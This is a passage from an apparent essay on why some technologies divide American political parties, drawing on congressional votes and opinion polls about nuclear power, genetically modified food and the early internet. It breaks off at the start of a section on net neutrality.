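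| Vote | President's position | Against the reactor | For the reactor | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, 1975 | Ford in favour | 136 | 227 | 37% |
| House, September 1977 | Carter opposed | 162 | 246 | 40% |
| House, July 1978 | Carter opposed | 157 | 238 | 40% |
| House, July 1979 | Carter opposed | 182 | 237 | 43% |
| House, July 1981 | Reagan in favour | 186 | 206 | 47% |
| Senate, 1981 | Reagan in favour | 46 | 48 | 49% |
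| House, December 1982 | Reagan in favour | 217 | 196 | 53% |
| Senate, December 1982 | Reagan in favour | 48 | 49 | 49% |
| Senate, October 1983 | Reagan in favour | 56 | 40 | 58% |

Opposition grew steadily under presidents of both parties. The 1979 vote came four months after the Three Mile Island accident, but the share against the reactor rose less than 4 points from the year before. Part of that rise may be due to the amendment itself, a compromise that offered money to design a different breeder reactor.

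Reagan's support for the breeder did not unite his party behind it. Senators Dale Bumpers, an Arkansas Democrat, and Gordon Humphrey, a conservative New Hampshire Republican, proposed the 1981 cut. Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, had opposed the breeder while in Congress. Conservatives objected to the cost, which had risen from $500 million in 1972 to $3.2 billion in 1981, with most of the increase falling on taxpayers. Southern Exposure's *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Bagged* (1984) lists the groups that joined forces against it, including the right-wing Heritage Foundation, Ralph Nader's Congress Watch, the National Taxpayers Union, the Machinists Union and the Sierra Club.

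The Senate ended the project in October 1983, although its Republican majority leader, Howard Baker of Tennessee, had fought for years to save it. Democrats held 45 seats, so at least 11 of the 56 votes against the reactor came from Republicans.

Clinch River is an imperfect test of views on nuclear power, because a senator could support nuclear power and still think this reactor a waste of money. But the votes do show that breeder reactors split both parties in Congress seven years after the platforms had diverged. The dispute was prominent enough to occupy three presidents, two of whom took strong public positions on it. Under the attention view, this should have set the parties against each other.

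By the 2010s members of Congress were more clearly divided. ProPublica's *House Vote 179* shows that 98% of Republicans (221 to 5) and 64% of Democrats (119 to 67) voted for a 2018 bill on storing nuclear waste, a gap of 34 points. Many of the bill's opponents objected to putting the waste in Nevada.

### What accidents did to opinion

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986, and three melted at Fukushima in Japan after the tsunami of March 2011. Support for nuclear power in the United States fell after each accident, but de Kirby and Nordhaus point out that it had also been falling before each one. It dropped 10 to 20 points in the decade before Three Mile Island.

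Chernobyl's effect on American opinion is the most doubtful. Two months after the accident, Gallup found that 73% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area, up from 60% in 1979 and 45% in 1976. But support for nuclear power in general had fallen more in the few years before the accident than it did afterwards, and in some polls it rose in the next six months. In one detailed historical analysis, the trend after Chernobyl was indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuation. Writers who expect a "Chernobyl moment" to turn the public against AI are therefore relying on a weaker precedent than they may suppose, at least in the United States.

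Accidents seem to attract public attention, since the number of survey questions about nuclear power jumped around the time of each one. Pollsters asked the most, however, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and amid fears that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction. The number of questions is a rough measure of attention, but it does not depend on what the parties were doing, so it can help to check the attention view. The best polling by party covers Fukushima. Between 2008 and 2018, support for nuclear power among Democrats and Republicans rose and fell together, and the gap between them hardly changed, while the gap on climate change kept growing. The accident seems to have made people in both parties warier without making the parties disagree more.

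The effect of Three Mile Island on the parties is harder to tell, because Gallup's regular series on nuclear power starts only in 1994, when Republicans already favoured it more than Democrats did. In 1980 Reagan ran on accelerating nuclear power, and as president he raised its federal funding by nearly 40% while cutting money for solar power and conservation by two-thirds. Jerry Brown, the Democratic governor of California, campaigned against nuclear power when he challenged Carter for the 1980 nomination. The accident gave politicians a reason to state positions that their parties had begun to take in 1976. Their supporters probably divided along party lines during the 1980s, but the dates are too uncertain to prove that they did so after the politicians.

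### Sweden and France

If nuclear power naturally suited one side of politics, we would expect the same kinds of party to have opposed it everywhere. *Nuclear Politics* (Jasper 1990) compares the United States with France and Sweden. The three governments had shared what Jasper calls technological enthusiasm since 1960, and their policies were very similar at the time of the 1973–74 oil crisis. Afterwards their policies diverged sharply.

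France launched a large nuclear building programme in 1974 and kept to it. François Mitterrand, a Socialist whose party had criticised the programme, became president in 1981. He cancelled one contested plant, at Plogoff in Brittany, but went on building others. In Sweden the main opponent of nuclear power was the Centre Party, which had begun as a farmers' party. The Social Democrats, who were close to the unions, had overseen the construction of the reactors. Thorbjörn Fälldin, the Centre leader, became prime minister in 1976 after campaigning against nuclear power, and his coalition broke up over the issue two years later. After a referendum in 1980, parliament voted to close all the reactors by 2010, but Sweden did not meet that deadline.

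Jasper uses the comparison to argue against explanations based only on political and economic structures. Those structures were much the same before and after 1974, so he thinks they cannot alone explain why similar policies diverged. He gives weight to the beliefs, personal histories and discretion of the people in charge. One can answer that structures matter only once there is opposition. The French government, which owned the electricity company, could ignore protesters more easily than the American government, which had to deal with state regulators, private utilities and the courts. *Government Credible Commitment to the Nuclear Power Industry* (2017) makes the related point that Japan, Britain and Germany also promoted nuclear power despite opposition similar to that in the United States.

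Sweden is the more useful case for party politics. The reactors and their dangers were much like those in America, yet the party of organised labour backed them and the Centre, a rural, non-socialist party, did not. A prediction based only on the features of the technology would have been wrong in at least one of the two countries. It is reasonable to argue, in defence of the identity view, that the Centre's belief in small communities made it a natural opponent of large power stations, but this would have been much harder to see in 1970.

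### Why polls give gaps from 10 to 28 points

In American polls since 2022, Republicans have been more supportive of nuclear power than Democrats on every question, but the size of the gap has varied widely. The figures come from Pew's 2025 survey and three Gallup reports, *Americans Divided on Nuclear Energy* (2022), *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025) and *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026).

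| Poll | View | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March 2022 | Favour using nuclear energy for electricity | 60% | 39% | 21 points |
| Gallup, March 2025 | Favour using nuclear energy for electricity | 74% | 46% | 28 points |
| Pew, spring 2025 | Favour more nuclear power plants | 69% | 52% | 17 points |
| Gallup, March 2026 | Want more emphasis on nuclear power | 52% | 42% | 10 points |
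| Gallup, March 2026 | Favour a nuclear plant in their area | 59% | 40% | 19 points |

Gallup and Pew reached gaps of 28 and 17 points within two months of each other in 2025. Most of the difference probably comes from independents. Gallup reported them separately, and 64% of them favoured nuclear energy, while Pew adds leaners to the parties. If leaners on both sides had the same views as independents in general, adding them to Gallup's figures in proportion to their share of adults in 2025 would give:

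Republicans and leaners = (27 × 74% + 15 × 64%) ÷ 42 = 70%

Democrats and leaners = (27 × 46% + 20 × 64%) ÷ 47 = 54%

The gap is 17 points, the same as Pew's, and both shares are within 2 points of Pew's figures. Republican leaners probably support nuclear power more than Democratic leaners do, so the correct gap is likely to be a little larger. Even so, the definition of a party seems to matter more here than the difference between using nuclear power and building more of it.

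The 10-point gap in 2026 comes from a Gallup poll that asked whether the country should put more, less or about the same emphasis on each of six energy sources. Gallup counted people who lean toward a party as members of it. People who like nuclear power but are content with the present amount could answer "the same", and 26% of adults gave that answer. If a quarter of the supporters in Pew's poll had chosen a middle answer, the Republican share would have fallen from 69% to 52% and the Democratic share from 52% to 39%, leaving a gap of 13 points. The 3-point difference between that gap and Gallup's could be due to chance or to a real increase in support among Democrats, whose support for more emphasis had risen by 10 points since 2021.

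Nuclear power had the smallest partisan gap of the six sources in 2026, partly because the parties had moved so far apart on the others. The gap was 59 points on wind, 49 on solar, 37 on oil, 31 on natural gas and 30 on coal. In 2019, the gaps on expanding solar and wind power were about as small as the one on nuclear, since large majorities of Republicans supported both. Republican support for wind and solar has since fallen a long way.

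The gap in Gallup's polls rose from 21 points in 2022, close to the average for the previous two decades, to 28 in 2025. The gap may have widened, but these two polls are not enough to show it. Gallup interviews about 1,000 adults each year, of whom roughly 270 would call themselves Democrats and 270 Republicans. With groups of that size, chance alone can shift the gap in one poll by about 8 points in either direction, and the change between two polls by about 11, which is more than the 7-point rise.

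Ann Bisconti, a pollster who has studied the subject since the 1980s, thinks that talk of polarisation is out of date. In her May 2026 survey, 77% favoured nuclear energy, only 5% were strongly opposed, and fewer than 10% were strongly opposed in any demographic group (Bisconti, 2026, *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey*). Most people were only "somewhat" for or against. This shows that opinions are mild, but mild opinions can still differ by party, and more Republicans than others were strongly in favour.

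The overall level of support in her surveys also deserves caution. The industry's main lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, set up her polling programme in 1983, according to Bisconti Research's *Public Opinion and Communications about Nuclear Energy*. *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2025) found 72% in favour a few months after Gallup found 61%. Excluding people who gave no opinion raises Gallup's figure to 64%. The remaining 8-point difference may come from her use of an online panel or from the questions people answered beforehand.

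### Energy scarcity and party leaders

De Kirby and Nordhaus argue that worry about the supply and price of energy raises or lowers support for nuclear power across the whole country, while party leaders and activists determine how far apart the two parties are on it. These two claims rest on different evidence.

As evidence that scarcity matters, they cite the political scientist Eric Smith, who found that support for building reactors rose with inflation and petrol prices, after accounting for the Three Mile Island accident. A later analysis by Gupta and colleagues, covering nearly half a century of polls, found that energy insecurity explained about as much of the variation in support as the three big accidents combined. In Bisconti's 2026 survey, 44% of people who called energy a very serious problem strongly favoured nuclear power, compared with 20% of everyone else.

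Energy scarcity probably raises support for nuclear power, but it cannot be the only thing that has done so since 2022. Gallup found that the share of Americans who worry a great deal about the availability and affordability of energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025, while support for nuclear energy rose from 51% to 61%. Supporters' stated reasons also vary with the question. In a 2016 University of Texas poll, 80% of supporters gave a steady, reliable supply as their top reason. When Pew let supporters answer in their own words in 2025, 40% said that nuclear power was clean or low in carbon, and 10% mentioned reliability.

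It is much clearer that scarcity did not create the party gap. In 2025 about 38% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans worried a great deal about energy. If worry raises support by the 24 points in Bisconti's survey, that 5-point difference should put Democrats about 1 point ahead of Republicans in support. Republicans are actually ahead, by a much larger margin.

There is less evidence that leaders created the party gap. The platforms diverged before national support collapsed, and Reagan and George W. Bush promoted nuclear power prominently, which gave Republicans a cue. But if leaders created the gap, it must have opened among voters in the 1970s, after the leaders moved, and de Kirby and Nordhaus cite no study that measures it through that decade. They also report Kahan's finding that cultural values account for almost all of the differences between men and women, and between racial groups,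 in how people see environmental risks, including nuclear power. They reconcile this with their own argument by saying that values matter most among activists and experts, who then pass their conclusions on to everyone else.

Their evidence that most people have no settled opinion makes this plausible. In one survey, nearly 20% of those who opposed nuclear energy also wanted the country to rely on it more. People with such unsettled views could easily follow their party's lead. The Breakthrough Institute has an interest in the conclusion because it advises nuclear advocates to win over egalitarian opinion leaders, which makes sense only if those leaders can change their followers' minds. The argument is probably right about how the party gap began, mainly because accidents, energy prices and the differences between men and women cannot explain the gap.

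### Why both parties have warmed since 2020

Between 2020 and 2025, support for more nuclear plants in Pew's surveys rose by 16 points among Republicans and by 15 among Democrats. A majority of each party now favors more plants, but the gap between the parties barely changed, going from 16 points to 17. Nuclear News' *America's voting public shows inertia on climate change* (2024) reports a similar general trend in an academic survey, in which nuclear power was the only energy source to have gained support since 2013.

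Democratic leaders changed their position first, largely because of climate change. Reactors emit no carbon dioxide while they run, and emissions had risen in several states after reactors closed. The 2020 Democratic platform endorsed existing and advanced reactors, forty years after the party promised to retire nuclear plants. Biden put $1.8 billion for reactors into his 2022 budget and offered $6 billion to keep struggling plants open. In 2022, California's Democratic legislature voted to extend the life of Diablo Canyon, the state's last nuclear plant.

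Democratic voters followed slowly, if at all. In March 2022 only 39% of them favoured nuclear energy, about the same share as Pew had found with a different question two years earlier. Gallup found that people who worried a great deal about climate change were the most opposed, with 34% in favour and 62% against, while 70% of those who worried little or not at all were in favour. Democratic politicians had therefore come to support nuclear power because of climate change well before the voters who worried about it most. By 2025, 46% of Democrats favoured nuclear energy.

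Republican leaders needed less persuading. Trump issued four executive orders in 2025 to expand nuclear capacity, and the tax and spending law he signed that July kept many of the tax incentives for nuclear power, while his party turned against wind and solar. Congress had already passed a bill to speed up the licensing of new reactors almost unanimously in 2024, by 393 to 13 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. Even if all 13 opponents in the House were Democrats, the party gap on that vote would be only about 7 points.

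Demand for electricity gave both parties another reason to support nuclear power. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon pledged to support a large increase in nuclear power because their AI data centres need more electricity than they expect other sources to supply. Companies have also planned to reopen closed plants, including the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Politicians who want the investment and those who fear that data centres will raise household bills can both support new generating capacity.

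Support rose by similar amounts in both parties while their leaders agreed, as Zaller's model predicts. But inflation also rose in those years, and energy prices jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. These changes would have raised support in both parties whatever the leaders did. If energy prices fell while leaders of both parties still backed nuclear power, and Democratic support held up or kept rising, the change in Democratic leaders' position would be the better explanation.

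## Genetically modified food: why a disputed technology did not divide the parties

Genetically modified (GM) food had a lot in common with nuclear power when it reached American shops in the 1990s. A few large companies controlled it, and environmental groups campaigned against it, warning of dangers that people could not see. Scientists make GM crops by changing a plant's genes, often by adding one from another species, so that the plant resists pests or survives weedkiller. Most processed food in the United States contains at least one GM ingredient, according to Pew Research Center's *Public opinion about genetically modified foods and trust in scientists*. Americans disagree about whether GM food is safe, but the disagreement is within both parties rather than between them.

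### Polls by party

In 2016, 39% of Americans said that GM food was worse for people's health than other food, 48% saw no difference and 10% thought it was better. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to say it was worse, at 39% and 40%, according to Pew Research Center's *The New Food Fights* (2016). In each party, 16% cared a great deal about the issue.

*Public Perspectives on Food Risks* (Funk, Kennedy and Hefferon, 2018) reports that the share of all adults who thought GM food was worse for health had risen to 49% by 2018. It also covers other food risks. The pesticide figures in the last row of the table come from Pew Research Center's *Americans, Politics and Science Issues*, which uses a 2014 survey.

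| Year | View | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | GM food is worse for health | 39% | 40% | 1 point |
| 2018 | GM food is worse for health | 52% | 47% | 5 points |
| 2018 | GM food will very likely harm the population's health | 21% | 25% | 4 points |
| 2018 | GM food will very likely harm the environment | 18% | 24% | 6 points |
| 2018 | GM food will very likely increase the world's food supply | 28% | 34% | 6 points |
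| 2018 | Food additives are a serious health risk | 43% | 56% | 13 points |
| 2014 | Food grown with pesticides is safe to eat | 39% | 23% | 16 points |

The 5-point gap in 2018 could be due to chance. Pew's margin of error was about 4 points for men and for women, and its sample of each party was slightly smaller, so a difference between the parties could be off by nearly 6 points. The gaps on GM food also point in different directions. Republicans were slightly more likely to call it worse for health, while Democrats were slightly more likely to expect both harm and benefits from it.

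Opinion differed much more between other groups than between the parties. In 2018, 56% of women and 43% of men said GM food was worse for health. Among people who cared a great deal about the issue, 80% said so, compared with 20% of those who cared little or not at all. But the parties had similar shares of people who cared a great deal, 24% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans, so even this 60-point difference would add only about 3 points to the party gap (5% of 60).

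The parties did disagree about pesticides and additives, which also come from large companies. General distrust of the food industry therefore cannot explain why GM food did not divide them.

### Kahan's comparison with climate change

Kahan's research on cultural cognition led him to expect disputes over risk to follow people's values, and he has repeatedly checked whether the dispute over GM food does. He asks people to rate the risk from many things on a scale from 0 to 7. On climate change, liberals who know more science are more worried and conservatives who know more are less worried, according to a summary of his work in the National Research Council's *Public Engagement on Genetically Modified Organisms* (2015). On GM food, people who understand science better are slightly less worried whether they lean left or right, he reports on the Cultural Cognition Project website. This difference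 explains less than 2% of the variation in people's answers.

General fearfulness predicts views of GM food better than politics does. Kahan combined people's ratings of six unrelated dangers, including carjackings, lift crashes and children drowning in swimming pools, into what he calls a "scaredy-cat" scale. People who scored high on it tended to worry more about GM food, though the link was modest. He notes on the Cultural Cognition Project site that the scale has no meaningful link with political outlook.

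There is one exception. In the 2010 General Social Survey, conservatives were slightly less worried than liberals about GM crops, with a correlation of −0.12 among about 1,190 people. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of the variation that one measure explains:

(−0.12)² = 0.0144, or about 1.4%

The link is tiny but probably real, since a correlation this large would appear by chance in fewer than one in a hundred samples of this size. Kahan discusses a possible reason on the Cultural Cognition Project site. The survey asked whether GM crops harm the environment, not whether the food is safe, and people may have recognized their side from the word "environment" alone. Pew's 2018 figures offer weak support for this. Democrats were slightly more worried than Republicans about the environment, while Republicans were, if anything, slightly more worried about health.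 If the explanation is right, campaigners could have widened the gap by presenting GM food mainly as an environmental issue.

### Why it was not the left's version of climate denial

Some writers have described opposition to GM food as the left's equivalent of climate denial. In a 2015 Slate essay, Will Saletan blamed it partly on "a leftist war on science". Josh Rosenau's reply for NCSE, *When Is A War on Science Partisan?*, conceded part of the comparison. In a Pew survey, scientists and the public disagreed more about the safety of GM food than about climate change or evolution. Many of the best-known campaigners were also on the left. Saletan told Rosenau that he had meant the campaigners, not the public.

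Among the public, opposition to GM food was about as common on the right as on the left. Rosenau found that about one in three liberals in the 2006 General Social Survey said they would not eat it, as did about one in three conservatives. He reasoned that if Greenpeace and similar groups had shaped these opinions, refusal would have been concentrated among liberals. It is hard to believe that the groups were as influential among conservative Republicans as among liberal Democrats, so they probably had little influence on the public.

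Religion mattered more than ideology. Of people who prayed at least once a day, 38% said they would refuse GM food, compared with 18% of those who prayed less often. Rosenau suggests that many people find it disgusting to move genes between species, and that conservatives may be more sensitive to disgust. Religious unease, more common on the right, could then offset environmental worry, more common on the left, which would help explain why there was no party gap. Kahan's results suggest a simpler explanation, that some people worry about most things, which would not divide the parties either.

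Most members of Congress who opposed GM food were Democrats, but they were demanding labels. A person can accept that GM food is safe and still want to know which products contain it, so support for labels is not evidence that someone rejects the science.

### Whether too few people were paying attention

Most Americans knew very little about GM food. In a 2013 survey of 1,148 adults by William Hallman of Rutgers University, described in the workshop summary, 25% had not known that GM food existed, 66% had never talked about it with anyone, and only 25% believed they were eating it. *About half of U.S. adults are wary of health effects* (Funk 2020) found that 29% had heard a lot about GM food in October 2019, the same share as in 2016 and 2018.

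The attention view can easily explain why such an obscure technology stayed out of party politics. That explanation would be stronger if the parties had differed among people who were paying attention, but there is no sign that they did. People who cared a great deal about GM food came from both parties in similar proportions, and Drummond and Fischhoff found little political disagreement even among people who knew more science. On climate change and nuclear power, by contrast, supporters of the two parties who follow the subject disagree widely.

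Kahan makes the stronger claim that most Americans have no opinion about GM food and that pollsters create one by asking. If he is right, the lack of a party gap in the polls means little, because random answers would produce no gap either. Some of Pew's results support him. When Pew first asked about health effects in 2018, 26% were not sure. Between 2016 and 2018, the share of people with little scientific knowledge who called GM food worse for health rose from 29% to 52% after Pew added a sentence to the survey saying that the technique adds genes from other organisms.

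But random answers could not produce a 60-point difference between people who care a great deal and people who care little. About a fifth of Americans seem to have real opinions about GM food, and they do not divide by party either.

Jayson Lusk, an agricultural economist, found a similar pattern across food policy when he and two colleagues repeated a 2011 survey in 2018. According to Purdue University's *Americans on both sides come together over food policy* (2020), the parties moved closer on organic and local food, mainly because Republicans came to want more government action. Lusk thinks people had no party position to rely on because politicians and the press had given the subject so little attention. But Democrats moved further towards government control of food technology, so the parties may not have converged on GM food itself.

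### Labels on the ballot

Campaigners who could not stop companies selling GM food tried to make them label it. In November 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on many GM foods. Early polls showed large majorities in favour. Monsanto, the leading seed company, and other seed and food companies then spent about $46 million opposing it, while supporters spent about $9 million. The measure lost with 49% of the vote.

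The California Democratic Party endorsed Proposition 37, but many Democrats did not follow its advice. President Obama won 60% of the state's vote on the same day. Even if every vote for labels came from an Obama supporter, about 11% of voters, or nearly one in five of his supporters, chose him but voted against labels or left the question blank. The true share must have been larger, since some Republicans voted for labels.

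Voters in Washington State rejected a similar measure in 2013, also with 49% in favour, after opponents outspent supporters by about $22 million to $8 million. Voters in Colorado and Oregon rejected labels in 2014. These campaigns set companies against activists and organic food sellers. The companies were paying for advertisements about a ballot question, so neither side needed to win over a party.

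State legislatures were more willing to act. *National Biotech Labeling Standards Rejected by Senate Democrats*, from the dairy industry's trade association, IDFA, lists Connecticut, Maine and Vermont as the states with labelling laws. Connecticut and Maine delayed theirs until enough neighbouring states had passed similar laws, but Vermont's took effect on 1 July 2016. Food companies then faced the prospect of different labels in different states, which gave them a strong reason to want a federal law that would override Vermont's.

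### The votes in Congress

Democratic and Republican politicians did divide over labels, at least for a while. In July 2015 the House passed a bill by Mike Pompeo, a Kansas Republican, that would have stopped states from requiring labels and kept labelling voluntary. A similar bill by Senator Pat Roberts, also a Kansas Republican, failed in the Senate in March 2016. In July 2016 Congress passed a compromise between Roberts and Debbie Stabenow, a Michigan Democrat. It still overrode state laws but required companies to disclose GM ingredients in words, with a symbol or through a code that shoppers could scan.

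The table shows support for each bill. The 2015 figures come from ProPublica, the March 2016 figures from the dairy association's account, and the July 2016 figures from ProPublica's *Senate Vote 123*. The Senate's two independents, who sat with the Democrats, count as Democrats.

| Vote | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, July 2015 (voluntary labels) | 230 of 242 (95%) | 45 of 183 (25%) | 70 points |
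| Senate, March 2016 (voluntary labels) | 45 of 52 (87%) | 3 of 45 (7%) | 80 points |
| Senate, July 2016 (compromise) | 42 of 49 (86%) | 21 of 44 (48%) | 38 points |

Mitch McConnell, the majority leader, cast one of the seven Republican votes against the March bill. He supported it but voted no so that he could bring it back later. The House passed the compromise by 306 to 117, with most members of both parties in favour, according to Agri-Pulse's *Historic GMO labeling compromise clears Congress* (2016), which called it a "sweeping victory for farm groups, food companies and the biotech industry". Obama signed it at the end of July.

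The compromise also had opponents on both sides. *KEY VOTE* (2016), from the conservative campaign group Heritage Action, urged senators to reject it, arguing that it replaced one state's bad law with a national requirement. Environmentalists had fought the March bill, and the League of Conservation Voters' *Genetically Modified Food Labeling* (2016) counted a vote against that bill as a vote for the environment. Environmentalists are part of the Democratic coalition, which helps to explain why nearly all Democratic senators opposed the March bill.

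Farming and state laws help to explain how Democrats voted in July. Both Democratic senators from Michigan and both from Minnesota, two large farm states, voted for the compromise. Both from Massachusetts, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington voted against it. So did all six senators from the three states with labelling laws, including a Republican and two independents. The three Democrats who had supported the industry's bill in March came from Indiana and North Dakota, which grow large amounts of GM maize and soybeans, and from Delaware, where the seed company DuPont was based. The California Grocers Association (2016) published a statement thanking the senior members of both parties on the farm committees.

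This supports the economic view more than the polls do. The industry had supporters in both parties because farm states elected both Democrats and Republicans, and it stopped insisting on voluntary labelling to get a law that enough Democrats could accept. In Wilson's terms, a labelling law imposes costs on a few companies and gives each shopper a small benefit, so the industry had a stronger reason to organise than shoppers did. The economic view correctly predicts that such an industry will try to settle a dispute before it becomes a lasting one between the parties.

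The votes are harder to reconcile with a simple version of the leadership view, in which voters divide whenever politicians do. The parties in Congress were 70 to 80 points apart in 2015 and early 2016, as wide a gap as on almost any issue, but Pew found a gap of only 1 point among the public in May and June 2016 and 5 points two years later. The Senate's March vote did attract some attention, as the bill was the third most viewed on Congress's website that week, according to ProPublica's *S.764*.

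Defenders of the leadership view have two good answers. First, politicians argued about labels, and neither party's leaders told supporters that the food was dangerous, whereas Pew asked about health. Second, the dispute in Congress was short. On race, voters began to sort by party about four years after the Senate did, and the two sides kept fighting throughout. On GM food, the president signed a compromise about a year after the first vote, and politicians then had little reason to mention it. A brief party fight over one rule does not seem enough to divide the public over a technology.

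### Europe

GM food became a far more prominent issue in Europe. The first large shipments arrived in 1996, the year the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. By then, many Europeans had stopped trusting official assurances that food was safe. In the European Commission's 2010 Eurobarometer survey, opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by about three to one. When the European Union let its members opt out of growing GM crops in 2015, more than half did, although they kept importing GM animal feed.

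Opposition to GM food in Europe did not follow the left-right divide. Governments led by the centre-right banned the growing of the main GM maize in France in 2008 and in Germany in 2009. Hungary's right-wing government wrote GM-free farming into the 2011 constitution. Spain grew more GM maize than any other EU country under both Socialist and conservative governments.

Political identification was also not a prominent factor in opinions about GM food outside the United States, according to a Pew Research Center (2020) study of 20 countries and territories. About half of the people surveyed called GM food unsafe. By contrast, views on climate and energy differed widely by politics, and supporters of right-wing populist parties differed from others on childhood vaccines.

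Kahan, by contrast, says that the European dispute divides people with different cultural outlooks. Both findings could be true, because people's views on equality and authority need not match whether they vote left or right, especially where there are many parties. The research he cites also dates from 2002, when the dispute was at its height. Either way, Europe counts against the idea that a prominent and frightening technology must divide left from right. Europe is a weaker test of the attention view, under which opposing sides form mainly in two-party systems.

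### The Make America Healthy Again movement

Make America Healthy Again (MAHA), a movement that began in the Republican coalition, could change this pattern. It blames chronic disease partly on food additives and pesticides. Its leader, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., is an environmental lawyer and prominent critic of the food industry who has campaigned against Monsanto. He ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2023, left the party to run as an independent, endorsed Donald Trump in 2024, and became Trump's health secretary.

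The movement's name quickly came to divide the parties. AgroLatam's *Public Support Slips for MAHA Health Campaign* (2025) describes a University of Illinois survey of people who had heard of the movement. Between May and August 2025, the share of Democrats with a very positive view fell by 16 points, while the share of Republicans hardly changed. In a February 2026 survey by the Napolitan News Service (2026), only 31% of voters knew what the initials MAHA stood for. Once told, 72% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats had a favourable view. The fall among Democrats looks like the backlash that Merkley and Stecula found among Republicans on climate change.

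The movement's concerns about food have not divided the parties in the same way. In May 2026, 49% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats put large food corporations among the three groups they most blamed for unsafe food, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Split on How Safe our Food Is* (2026). The KFF health tracking poll of April 2026 found that 31% of voters trusted the Democrats more on the safety of additives and pesticides, 27% trusted the Republicans more, and 31% trusted neither. Neither party is clearly more trusted on food safety, even though the Trump administration has made it a cause. Democrats had a much larger lead on vaccine policy, 41% to 25%, so not every subject Kennedy talks about has stayed out of party politics.

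These polls asked about the movement, additives, pesticides and companies, so they do not show whether the parties now disagree about GM food. Pew's party figures on GM food date from seven years before Kennedy's appointment. If Republicans follow Kennedy and Democrats react against him, Republicans should become the more worried party. The identity view would have predicted the opposite, given the technology's links with big business. Republicans were already more worried in 2018, by 5 points.

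Republican politicians also have reasons not to follow him. Farmers who grow GM crops are an important part of their coalition, and people see the party as close to the industry. Political Wire's *Republicans Can't Count on MAHA for the Midterms* (2026) reports a Politico poll in which Americans thought Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be influenced by food and pesticide lobbyists. In the same poll, 41% of Trump's 2024 voters thought his administration had not done enough to make the country healthier. A fight over GM food could therefore divide Republicans among themselves and leave the gap between the parties small.

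Republicans and Democrats did not divide over genetically modified food for more than twenty years, but this may not last, because for most of that time neither party had a prominent leader who campaigned against the food industry. Pew could test this by repeating its 2018 question on health with the same wording. If Republicans were more worried than Democrats by more than 10 points, that would suggest the parties had agreed only because their leaders had left the subject alone.

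## The internet: agreement on the network, division over who governs it

GM food stayed out of party politics partly because hardly any prominent politician tried to stop it. The internet had prominent champions in both parties from the start, and in the 1990s they competed for the credit. Hardly anyone in either party wanted to do without the network, but politicians later divided over how phone and cable companies should carry internet traffic, and both politicians and voters divided over what social media companies should delete.

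### The consensus of the 1990s

Al Gore, then a Democratic senator from Tennessee, was the main author of the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991, which paid for supercomputers and a fast network to link research institutions. Its 24 cosponsors included the Democrat John Kerry and the Republican Trent Lott, according to Causes' *The Gore Bill 'Creating the Internet' Became Law On This Date*. Both chambers passed it by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted. President George H.W. Bush, a Republican, signed it that December. In his remarks, published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991), he presented the law as the result of his own budget proposals and did not mention Gore.

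Newt Gingrich, who became the Republican Speaker of the House in 1995, was as enthusiastic as Gore. That January the magazine Wired described the two as "futurist politicians" in an "epic struggle", according to an archive of early internet predictions at Elon University. When Gore, then vice president, said in 1999 that he "took the initiative in creating the Internet", Republicans mocked him for claiming to have invented it. But Gingrich defended him in September 2000, two months before Gore lost the presidential election. Mental Floss' *Al Gore Really Did "Take the Initiative in Creating the Internet"* recounts that Gingrich called Gore the member of Congress who had worked "most systematically" to bring the internet about. Republicans would have had little reason to dispute Gore's credit for the internet if they had disliked it.

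The parties came closer to dividing over the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which let phone, cable and broadcasting companies enter each other's markets. The sources are ProPublica's *House Vote 635* and *House Vote 25*.

| House vote | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 (first version) | 208 of 226 (92%) | 97 of 195 (50%) | 42 points |
| February 1996 (final version) | 236 of 236 (100%) | 178 of 193 (92%) | 8 points |

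President Clinton had threatened to veto the first version. Negotiators changed it, Clinton endorsed the result, and most of the Democrats who had voted no switched to yes. Either the changes or the endorsement could explain their votes. The Senate approved the final version by 91 to 5, and Gore called it a "bipartisan victory", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Communications Law Overhaul Is OKd by Congress*.

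The Act included Section 230, which later became the centre of the dispute over social media. Chris Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote it in 1995. A New York court had just ruled that people could sue an online service over a user's libel because the service removed some other messages, which gave companies a reason to remove nothing. Under Section 230, a website is not legally the publisher of what its users post, even if it removes posts it finds objectionable. Cox (2020) gives his own account of the law's origins.

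The House passed Cox and Wyden's amendment by 420 votes to 4, and no member spoke against it, according to Above the Law's *Author Of Section 230 Chris Cox Says All The Critics Are Wrong* (2020). Even if all four opponents belonged to one party, support in the two parties would have differed by only about 2 percentage points. Congress also passed a rival plan by the Democratic senator James Exon, which made it a crime to put indecent material online where children could see it. The Supreme Court struck down Exon's plan in 1997 but left Cox and Wyden's amendment, known as Section 230, in place.

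The party gap in internet use must also be small. About 95% of American adults are online, so the gap between two parties of equal size can be at most 10 points. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019, and it fell among both Republicans and Democrats.

### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers must treat all lawful content alike. Without it, a provider such as Comcast could slow Netflix down unless Netflix paid for a "fast lane". According to Fortune (2017), cable companies and their equipment suppliers wanted to be free to charge for fast lanes, while Netflix and many other technology companies wanted rules against them.

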